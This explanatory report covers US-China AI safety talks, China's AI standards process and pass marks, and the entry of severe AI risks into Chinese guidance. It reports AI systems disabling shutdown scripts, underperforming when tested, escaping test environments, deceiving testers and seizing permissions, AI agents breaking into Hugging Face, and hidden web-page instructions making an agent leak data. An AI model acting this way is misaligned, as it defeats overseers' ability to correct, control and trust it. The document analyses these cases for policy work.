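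The texts agree on substance, mostly because they commit the governments to very little. Promises to exchange views and open a channel don't oblige either government to use the channel or change anything. According to Wu, the Chinese foreign ministry's statement on the whole summit ran to one page. It also mentioned a planned memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communications, which is separate from the AI channel.

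The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese official texts kept the ordinary Chinese term for AI. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

The difference in names could cause trouble later. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future AI that far exceeds human ability. An official who read the American text that way would conclude that the channel covers no existing system. Both governments clearly mean AI in general, but they should put that in writing before an incident occurs.

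### What happened in Shenzhen

It is uncertain whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Five days later, *What Should the China–US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* (Gilad Abiri, Caixin, 2026) still described the next round as set for November. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a separate session, named any delegates or published a result.

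Senior Chinese officials Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng and Huang Kunming joined Xi at the leaders' meeting, according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026). Bessent also travelled to Shenzhen, so the two men who had led the September talks could have continued them there. They may have done so privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the November round. There is no public sign that AI specialists from the two sides met.

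The "minimum guardrails" come from an interview Trump gave NBC on the day of the meeting. He said he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppress the technology. As far as outsiders can tell, the guardrails have no content yet.

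The Chinese account does not mention guardrails. Yang and Wang report that Xi called for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They also report that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, a list that sounds more like trade than safety.

The evidence for the understanding on military decisions is a statement by Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called it one of the trip's major achievements. Yang and Wang report only Xi's general remark about human control and nothing specific to the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that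 neither side had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the summit.

Even in Bessent's version, its scope is unclear. He spoke first of "any" military decision, then of "major military actions", and last of launching a major military operation. The widest reading would cover air-defence systems that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and neither military is likely to give up such systems. The narrowest would cover only the order to start an attack, and no commander is known to have let a machine make that decision.

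"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who approves hundreds of targets a day on a computer's advice is involved in each decision but may control very few of them. The 2024 statement is much narrower, but both governments endorsed its wording.

The summit went ahead despite new American restrictions. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. Asked whether this would affect the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson criticised exclusive groupings in AI but said the governments were still in contact about the meeting (Zeng, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: China and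 the US Remain in Communication on the Leaders' Meeting*).

The Chinese delegation used the AI talks in Geneva to complain about such restrictions, and in 2022 China suspended eight channels over a single visit to Taiwan. China cancelled nothing this time, which is mildly encouraging. But Xi was hosting the summit and wanted it to go well, so China had an unusually strong reason to be patient.

### What an incident channel needs

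A telephone line or a secure mailbox is easy to install. To make it useful, the two governments would have to settle at least four things:

- a definition of the incidents that each side must report
- named contacts on both sides who are always on duty
- a duty to answer, with a time limit
- protection for what the reporting side discloses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Negotiators could test a draft definition of a reportable incident by asking whether it would have required Washington to tell Beijing about this break-in. Roytburg reports that the United States proposed a channel for incidents that affect national security, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether a break-in at a private company qualifies. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Will China and the US Discuss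 in Their November AI Dialogue?*, a report by a Chinese state-media account, proposes covering any case in which a model escapes or gets out of control, which would almost certainly include the break-in. Each government could therefore follow the agreement as it understands it and still accuse the other of breaking it.

A definition can also be too broad. If every misbehaving agent triggered an alert, the officials on duty would soon stop reading the alerts. Aviation avoids this by defining accidents narrowly. The AI definition would have to include some near misses, because a warning is much less useful once an agent has caused serious harm in the other country.

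Public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The treasury secretary negotiated the channel, but the Treasury doesn't build or test AI models. Whoever receives an alert needs to understand it, or be able to reach someone who does at any hour, and needs permission to reply. Yang Fujia's rule of keeping officials out, which he set for the nuclear laboratories, would not suit an incident channel, because officials will run it and will need quick access to company engineers.

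An official could meet a duty to answer without giving a full explanation, by confirming within an hour that the message had arrived and saying when more would follow. The sender would then know that somebody had read the warning, and the receiving government would have time to find out what its own companies were doing.

Protecting what a government discloses may be the hardest part. If a Chinese model found an unknown flaw in widely used software and an attacker began to exploit it, a useful warning would describe the flaw, which the receiving government could then use for its own spying. That government could also use the warning as evidence for new sanctions or publicly accuse the sender of recklessness. The two governments could agree to use warnings only to contain the incident and to publish nothing without consent, but neither could verify that the other's intelligence agencies had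 complied.

Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said that laboratories must answer for what they do, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bessent Says China and the US Will Hold More AI Safety Talks in Shenzhen in Two Months*. Holding laboratories responsible is sensible, but a company that expects punishment may delay telling its government about an incident, and the government can't pass on what it doesn't know. Officials in Wuhan similarly kept information from Beijing in the first weeks of COVID-19.

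### Calls that went unanswered

China and the United States already have hotlines, and their record is poor. The two governments agreed in 1998 to set up a direct line between their presidents. After the Belgrade embassy bombing the next year, President Bill Clinton tried to call China's president, Jiang Zemin, to apologise. Jiang took about a week to accept the call.

In 2008 the two militaries agreed to set up another line, the Defense Telephone Link. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on it. The Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety. China's defence ministry later said the shooting had spoiled the atmosphere for a conversation.

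The equipment worked in both cases, but China's leaders treated talking as something they could withhold, and they did so when they were angry, which is when a crisis line matters most. They may also have wanted time to agree on a position. Kimmel thinks the balloon episode could foreshadow what happens to an AI hotline during a politically sensitive incident.

A 2015 cyber agreement came closer to what an AI channel would need. During a state visit by Xi, the two governments promised to respond in good time to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and to set up a hotline for requests that ran into difficulty. Ministers were to review how well this worked, but their meetings stopped after 2017. The promise that drew the most attention was that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to help its companies compete. Kimmel calls this promise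 short-lived and unenforceable because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. An AI agreement that required governments to report only "deliberate" misuse would fail for the same reason.

Berkowitz notes that journalists have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The actual line between Washington and Moscow, opened in 1963, carried written messages, and operators tested it every hour. Both features would suit an AI channel. A written alert reaches a duty officer even if no minister wants to talk, and it reduces the risk of misunderstanding a translation. Routine tests would make an unanswered message harder to excuse.

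American investigators got into China after the 2022 air crash under a standing rule, which suggests that the AI channel should involve leaders as little as possible. If officials used the channel several times a year for minor incidents, answering would be routine work and would carry less political meaning. But a serious incident could still send the decision whether to answer back to the leaders, as the balloon incident did.

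### Proposed agendas

Each side has indicated what it wants to discuss. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent said in September that he hoped for a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and attacks by non-state groups. According to a wire report, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added in November that the two sides expected to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release.

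A person close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up concrete questions in November. The account then set out three directions for the talks. The two sides could agree on how to grade risks, including what counts as a serious one. They could settle which incidents to report, how fast, what to share and what should follow if one side failed to report. They could also bring more countries into the discussion. A commentary by China Economic Net, *Jointly Promoting the Healthy and Orderly Development of Global AI* (2026), lists similar directions and adds joint research for the public good.

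The two lists fit together well on incidents, where the Chinese one is more detailed. They conflict on the role of other countries. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. Chinese officials, who helped launch a new international AI organisation in July, want something closer to global governance. It would be easier to finish the incident rules first and set aside the role of other countries.

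Abiri proposes a different next step, in which the governments discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent's interest in testing is consistent with this proposal, but exchanging good practice would not impose a duty on developers. The Trump administration has also resisted new duties for AI companies at home, so it is unlikely to accept them in an agreement with China.

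*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares more than 40 policy and company documents from both countries in their original languages. It finds considerable overlap in concern about whether AI systems are reliable and whether people can understand how they work. This comparison is useful for finding topics that neither side would reject outright, but it covers only the stated concerns of governments and companies and doesn't show what they would concede.

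The two governments can also use similar words for different aims. Kimmel points out that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he could mean protecting users or protecting China's technology from foreign threats. Officials could agree on such a phrase and discover only during an incident that they meant different things by it.

Kimmel used some of Siddiqui and colleagues' topics in the survey of experts that found former officials more pessimistic than participants in unofficial dialogues. Seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety work scored 12 topics from 1 to 5, once for how likely official talks were to make progress and once for how much progress would matter. Four topics did best on the two scores combined:

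- the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- controls on what AI models can do in biology
- risks from non-state groups
- nuclear risk

Specialists can discuss all of the first three items on the list in technical terms, and neither government wants terrorists to succeed. Stanford's nuclear workshops had started with terrorism for much the same reason. Kimmel found his thirteen participants through personal contacts and referrals. The group is too small to settle the order of the list, and it included no Chinese officials. But Bessent independently named non-state groups as a priority, which gives the result some support.

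Kimmel suggests a working group that begins with easy exchanges of information and moves to closer cooperation if those go well. The governments could also ask companies and researchers for public comments beforehand, as Washington did for the new Board of Trade. That would be simple and might help make up for the lack of any known technical delegation.

### Are the talks worth having?

Jeannette Chu, a former US export control official in Beijing, argues that the talks serve American security because they show Americans where China is going with AI and where it has failed. Chow quotes her asking whether the United States wants to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Using dialogue as a source of intelligence also gives Chinese officials a good reason to reveal very little, and even the nuclear dialogues took years to become candid.

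Sceptics expect the talks to yield little. Kimmel writes that some think long negotiations suit China because nothing changes while they go on. Both governments may also want a dialogue mainly to have something to announce. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which she thinks makes it very hard for them to take strong action together.

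The results so far support the sceptics. Since May 2026 the two governments have held one known exchange on the margins of trade talks, published two short texts and made some remarks that they have not put into a joint text. But there is no sign that the United States gave up any chip controls or showed China any sensitive technology in return for the talks. The danger in such talks is that officials will rely on a warning that never comes, which is a reason to test the channel early rather than abandon it.

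Kimmel answers the sceptics partly by arguing that export controls belong in economic talks, which leaves AI safety officials free to work on risks that both countries share. At the moment, Bessent and He handle both. They have the attention of their presidents and meet often, so they were well placed to start an AI dialogue quickly, but they are also bargaining over tariffs, rare earths and a trade truce that expires in January 2027. A similar link to the nuclear energy trade may have hurt the official work on nuclear security.

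Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, quoted by Wu, sees the new emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders. For AI, that would mean giving the channel its own staff, who could keep it running if the trade talks broke down. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They could show that the channel is real by announcing who will answer it and when its first test message will be sent.

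## How China makes AI standards

Bessent expects the American and Chinese governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced AI models before release. China would come to such talks with written practices, because it sets out much of what it expects from AI companies in technical standards. These documents describe how to do or measure something, such as how many questions a company should ask a chatbot before launching it. Many are officially voluntary, but a company that ignored the main safety standard for chatbots would struggle to get its chatbot approved.

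### Who writes the standards

The Standardization Administration of China approves projects for national standards and issues the finished texts together with its parent agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation. Technical committees do the writing, with members from companies, universities and state institutes. Three committees matter most for AI:

- TC260, the national cybersecurity committee, writes many of the AI safety standards. By April 2026 it had published more than 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by a European project that monitors Chinese standards.
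- SC42, the AI subcommittee of the national information technology committee, covers basic terms, technology, risk management and trustworthiness. It is the Chinese counterpart of an AI subcommittee run by ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, as SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) explains.
- TC01 belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which set it up in December 2024 to write standards for the AI industry. Its 41 members included managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024).

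The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has more power over AI safety standards than any of these committees. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls it "the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data, and AI". TC260 is formally a committee of the Standardization Administration, but Carnegie describes it as an organisation under the CAC. The CAC also decides whether a public chatbot may launch, so it influences both how TC260 writes standards and how officials apply them.

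State institutes do much of the daily work. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) runs the secretariats of TC260 and SC42 and leads many drafting groups. The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)*, translated by Georgetown University's CSET, notes that CESI is subordinate to the industry ministry. An institute of one ministry therefore staffs a committee that another regulator guides. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, also helps draft TC260's texts. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another institute under the industry ministry, tests AI models.

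So many bodies are involved that their work overlaps. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* describes the industry ministry's committee as eager to lead, although SC42 had already produced more than 80 national and sector standards. In 2024, the ministry, the CAC, the state planning agency and the Standardization Administration jointly issued a guide to coordinate AI standards (CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*). CESI's presence in so many of the groups probably also helps coordination.

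TC260 gave AI safety its own working group, WG9, in March 2026. Until then, a group that also covered quantum computing handled the subject. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and all the vice-chairs come from state institutes, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI. WG9 had 89 member organisations by April.

### Types of standard

Chinese standards differ in who issues them and whether they are mandatory. The letters at the start of a standard's number show its type.

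| Type | Issuer | Legal force | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB | Standardization Administration and its parent agency | Mandatory | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| GB/T | The same | Recommended | GB/T 45654-2025, on the safety of generative AI services |
| GB/Z | The same | Guidance | GB/Z 185-2026, on connecting AI agents |
| Industry standard | A ministry | Recommended | A planned standard on AI safety governance |
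| Group standard | An association | Voluntary | T/ISC 0094-2025, on what AI agents should be able to do |
| TC260 document | TC260 or its secretariat | None of its own | TC260-003, on the safety of generative AI services |

Group standards are the furthest from the state's formal system. The Internet Society of China, an industry association, published the one in the table on 26 December 2025, and it took effect a month later.

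TC260 can respond to a new problem most quickly by issuing its own documents. These include "practice guides", which its secretariat organises and publishes, according to TC260's January 2026 draft guide on AI applications. The guides are not national standards, so the Standardization Administration doesn't have to approve them.

TC260 adopted a practice guide on labelling AI-generated content 17 days after publishing the draft. It published the draft on 8 August 2023, closed the comment period on 11 August and adopted the guide on 25 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC 260 Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards*. The mandatory national standard on labelling took effect two years later, in September 2025. For generative AI services, TC260 also issued a quick document first and a national standard afterwards.

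### From proposal to publication

A national standard goes through seven steps. The cases here are from 2024 to 2026.

1. Proposal. Members of a working group suggest projects, and so do government bodies. WG9 discussed eight new proposals at its first meeting, on 31 March 2026. The CAC proposed a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, which the group also discussed.
2. Project approval. The Standardization Administration decides whether to go ahead. It approved the agent standard that July, about three and a half months after the meeting.
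3. Drafting. One or more lead organisations assemble a group. The state-owned phone company China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT lead the work on agents. TC260 may also invite experts to join, as it did for a standard on grading the risks of AI applications (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).
4. Public comment. Members of the working group vote on whether a draft is ready. On 18 July 2026, WG9 voted on six guidance documents for particular sectors, including finance, health and education, according to the news portal Sina. The public had about two months to comment on the generative AI standard.
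5. Expert review. The drafters revise the text, and the ministry or committee in charge organises a technical review.
6. Approval and publication. The Standardization Administration and its parent agency issue the standard and set the date when it takes effect. For generative AI, they allowed about six months between the two.
7. Revision. The Standardization Administration approves revisions as projects too, so a revised text again goes through drafting, comment and review.

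The Standardization Administration of China controls the beginning and end of this process. Its approval notice for the agent standard, *Notice on Issuing 29 Mandatory National Standard Plans* (2026), told ministries and committees to consult widely and keep strictly to the schedule, but left the technical content to them. Someone who wants to change a test method or pass mark would do better to persuade the lead drafters before the comment period than to write to the Standardization Administration afterwards.

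The whole process takes a year or more. The generative AI standard took 11 months from public draft to publication, even though the drafters started from a finished TC260 document. WG9's leaders expect to publish a mandatory standard on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, in April 2027, a year after they introduced it. The CAC issued a regulation on these services in April 2026, so the drafters have to revise the standard to match.

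### How a recommended standard becomes binding

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to get a security assessment and register with the CAC if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The rules don't define a safe service, but SESEC explains that TC260-003, which TC260 released in early 2024, gave companies and officials clear criteria for the assessment.

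TC260-003 tells companies to assess their services using the document's methods and submit the assessment report when they register. No law requires a chatbot to score 90% on TC260's test, but a company without a convincing report has little chance of approval. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, calls the document a key reference for companies seeking registration. The national standard that followed is also only recommended, but its introduction says it supports registration and testing.

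TC260-003 allows a company to use a different safety measure if it proves that the measure works as well. A company that doesn't meet a requirement must explain why, and if it has already tried to meet it, it must also describe how it will do so later. An assessment can therefore conclude that a service only partly meets the requirements, and officials decide whether that is good enough.

According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, every company also talks to the CAC's provincial office before it applies, although no rule requires this. If so, companies and officials settle some of the real requirements in private. An American tester could read all the published standards and still not know how strictly the CAC applies them.

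### The generative AI requirements, 2023 to 2025

TC260 published the first draft of its generative AI security requirements on 11 October 2023 and took comments for two weeks (Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). It released the final version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024, with an added clause on the supply of chips and software (CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024).

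The draft national standard came out on 17 May 2024 (CSET, *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*), and the comment period ran until 22 July (Geopolitechs 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*). The government issued the final text, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The national standard took just over two years from the first draft, but companies could work from TC260-003 for most of that time.

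CESI and CNCERT head the list of drafters of both texts. TC260-003 lists 35 organisations and the national standard 41, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax, several universities and a police research institute. Yao Xiangzhen and Hao Chunliang are among the first three people named on both texts and on the January 2026 practice guide. A fairly small group of specialists therefore seems to do much of the work on successive texts. The listed companies know what is technically possible, but they also helped set the pass marks for their own products.

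English versions call these texts either "safety" or "security" requirements because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the national standard, mostly uses "safety" because the text deals more with accidents than with deliberate attacks.

Both versions list the same 31 risks, in five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful falsehoods.
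- Nine are forms of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets or infringing copyright.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation and health.
- Two apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice: seriously inaccurate answers, and answers that are not wrong but don't help.

The national standard added several requirements. Companies must regularly check their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Models that run on a user's phone or computer need a safety module and a way to receive updates. The test questions must cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as images and video.

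The national standard also loosened other requirements or dropped them from the main text. It no longer requires companies to assess their chip supply or to build only on foundation models registered with the regulator, though the CAC can still insist on registration. It also omits TC260-003's warning about long-term risks. TC260-003 required companies to act against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, but now each company sets its own limit. The risk list and most of the test details are in appendices marked "for reference", although the main text still requires 90% of the model's answers to be free of the listed risks.

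CSET's editors point out that the final standard has much more detail than the draft on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. They doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures, because its AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### What a company has to do

A Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot checks a random sample of text from each website or data supplier before collecting data from it. If more than 5% of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", the company can't use that source. It checks again after collecting the data, then filters everything. It also keeps licences, contracts and records of consent to show that it may use the material.

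People then label some of the data to teach the model which answers are useful and which are unsafe. The company has to train and test these workers. No one may both label and review data in the same task, and somebody must review every safety label.

Next, the company builds the tools for its assessment:

- a list of at least 10,000 keywords for catching forbidden content, updated every week
- at least 2,000 questions designed to bring out the 31 risks, updated every month
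- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse

The last set of questions discourages companies from making their chatbots refuse every sensitive question. It covers China's political system, history, religious and other beliefs, and national heroes, along with gender and health. The chatbot must answer nearly all of these questions while avoiding the 31 risks.

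The company then draws random samples and compares the results with the pass marks.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
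| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

People and software both check the answers to the risk questions, and the model must score at least 90% on each check. TC260-003 also sets out how to write the report. In it, the company records whether it meets each requirement and gives evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, three people sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person who checked that the service is legal.

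Once the service launches, the company has to employ people to monitor it, handle complaints and repeat the safety assessment after important updates to the model.

### What the tests can miss

A company can write the questions, run the test and mark the answers itself, whereas aviation regulators take part in testing a new aircraft. Chinese officials can use the national standard to do their own checks, but the company's report may still be much of their evidence.

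The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to train a model, but the main text doesn't tell the company to keep those questions out of the final assessment. The score could then be misleading, as a score on a shared test set would be if the developer had trained on it. Monthly updates to the questions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

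The pass marks are averages, so they can hide a complete failure on one risk. A bank of 2,000 risk questions needs only 50 on terrorism and extremism, or 2.5% of the total. A chatbot that answered all 50 dangerously and everything else well would score about 97.5%, above the pass mark of 90%. It might also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions in that test were about terrorism, and the chatbot answered those 20 but refused the rest, it would score about 96% and usually pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

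The list of risks mostly covers the content a model generates. It has no separate category for helping with a cyberattack or for a model that escapes human control. This was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but an AI agent can delete files or send money without generating any prohibited content. AI Safety in China reports that in CAICT's results for early 2026, agents running on users' devices rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

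The standard also applies only to services for the public, so a developer could use a powerful model internally without this assessment. A registered chatbot has probably passed a serious check of its everyday answers, but registration provides little evidence about rare failures or dangerous abilities.

### New standards for agents

Chinese agencies turned their attention to AI agents with some urgency in early 2026, after an agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China. On 5 February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database of security risks in some versions. In mid-March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could cause the agent to leak data. By early April, TC260 had drafted a practice guide on installing, using and removing OpenClaw safely.

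The CAC's mandatory standard will have more force. It covers an agent's whole life, from design to maintenance, according to SESEC's April report. The draft deals with how an agent identifies itself, which tools and system permissions it may use, when a human has to step in and how to shut the agent down in an emergency. It also covers the logs that investigators would need after an incident.

Some participants objected that the term "agent" was still unclear, that the technology was immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. In April the draft applied broadly to agents that use tools on a device or in the cloud. By July, when the project was approved, Xinhua said the project focused on products and services for the public. The drafters may have narrowed the scope in response to the objections, though neither SESEC nor Xinhua says so. A narrower standard would be easier to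 enforce but might miss agents that companies use internally.

Other texts deal with parts of the problem:

- A proposed TC260 standard on data would check an agent's actions while it runs, for instance when it calls a tool or stores something in its long-term memory. For some high-risk operations, two people would have to approve.
- TC260 took comments on a practice guide about agents that interact with each other from 29 July to 12 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network Security Standard Practice Guide on AI Agent Interaction Security Requirements*. The draft covers identity checks, access control and secure communication (MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026)).
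- GB/Z 185-2026 describes how agents from different companies can identify, find and work with each other. CESI led more than 30 organisations in writing its eight parts, as Ma reported in *Eight National Standards on AI Agent Interconnection Officially Released*.
- The industry ministry has planned standards on agent interfaces and on the security of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used method for connecting models to tools, according to the technology site DoNews.

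GB/Z 185-2026 shows how these texts combine safety with industrial policy. It gives agents a verifiable identity, which would help investigators trace a harmful action. It also lets products from different companies work together, so that businesses can adopt agents more cheaply. The business news outlet Yicai reports that there is no general agreement on existing international protocols and that they don't fully meet the industry's needs. Chinese officials therefore have both commercial and safety reasons to promote the standard.

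### Plans for frontier models

The government wants many more AI standards. Yicai reports that an action plan by the market regulator, the industry ministry and others covers 146 national standards projects. In August 2026 an industry ministry official said China had already formulated nearly 200 key AI standards (China Daily, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). Many of these concern computing equipment or particular industries, so the totals are a poor measure of how much China regulates the most capable models.

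TC260's priorities for 2026 suggest that applications come first. The priorities are AI application grading, assessments of organisations' security skills, human-like services, agents, safety guardrails, and data protection. None is specifically about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. A standard on guardrails could still apply to them, and at WG9's first meeting Zhou Bowen called for anticipating frontier risks. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that in May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards with more than 200 organisations.

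Testing programmes have moved faster than the formal standards. In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its AI Safety Benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The benchmark now covers much more than the 31 risks, but developers don't have to pass it to launch a service, and the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects. In July the authorities began building another benchmark for large models, covering concerns such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

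In September 2025, TC260 also released a practice guide that could help negotiators working on the government channel for AI incidents. It sets out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, according to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China. American officials could ask which grades of incident China would report to them. The guide does not bind companies, but it would give the two sides definitions to start from.

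TC260's overall plan for AI safety standards may be the best indication of what it will write next. The committee published the first version in January 2025 to put its 2024 safety framework into practice. It has since updated the framework, and the government issued version 3.0 in September 2026 (China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026)). In April, AI Safety in China expected a new standards plan to be among WG9's first tasks. If that plan includes a standard for frontier models, their developers will have an early sign of what the CAC may later ask them to prove.

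## How severe AI risks entered Chinese guidance

Chinese guidance has mentioned the loss of human control over AI since September 2024, when TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 plans its AI safety standards around this framework, so a risk in it may later become a requirement for companies. Researchers in China and abroad described most of the severe risks before officials did. Some of the foreign work clearly shaped texts by Chinese laboratories and companies, but there is much less evidence that it shaped TC260's texts.

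### Three versions of the framework

China's government endorsed concerns about severe AI risks before TC260 wrote about them. In November 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments at a British summit expressed concern about controlling advanced AI and about its use in biotechnology and cyberattacks. In May 2024, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024) warned of malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, who co-wrote the paper, work at Tsinghua University, which published a full Chinese translation.

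TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) followed four months later. On misuse, it warned specifically that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design and obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that people could use it to build cyber weapons that find and exploit software flaws automatically. It covered loss of control in one sentence, the last in its list of risks, under the heading of ethics. That sentence said future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and attempt "to seize control from humans".

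The remedies suited some risks better than others. To keep AI systems from helping with weapons, developers were to exclude sensitive data from training and trace how people used their systems. The first remedies for ethical risks were filtering training data and checking outputs, which would do little to stop a system that copies itself.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added the risk that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before seeking power, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a Carnegie analysis by Sheehan and Singer (2025), describes other additions, including emergency controls for extreme situations, among them "circuit breakers and one-click control".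 Version 2.0 also warns that terrorists could learn about weapons from AI systems that look up documents, and that openly published models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. For flaws that spread from open models to the products built on them, it proposes only stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

The biggest change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, is that it treats some of the feared behaviour as having already happened. It lists misbehaviour by models alongside false answers among ordinary technical faults, and says that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. Version 1.0's list of risks did not include models deceiving their testers.

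A box in the new text gives three examples from unnamed "industry reports". Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. The preface adds that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether this outruns their ability to control it.

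Version 3.0 also has separate sections on agents and robots. It warns that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack a computer network, which in severe cases could cause widespread incidents without warning. The 2024 version was concerned mainly with people using AI to carry out attacks.

### Severe risks without pass marks

The framework describes deceptive behaviour but gives no test for it. It also has no pass mark for deception comparable to the 90% in TC260's chatbot standard, and no level at which a developer must delay a release.

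Version 2.0 introduced a way to grade risks. SESEC lists five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. Version 3.0 keeps the same three criteria. These factors can help a hospital regulator decide which systems need more attention, but they are too general to determine whether a particular model is too dangerous to release.

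Suppose testers ask people without biological training to plan a difficult laboratory procedure, and 5% succeed with an ordinary search engine while 15% succeed with a new model. Someone still has to decide whether tripling the success rate is acceptable, which procedures to test and how skilled the volunteers should be. They can't decide any of this from knowing that the model is intelligent and widely used.

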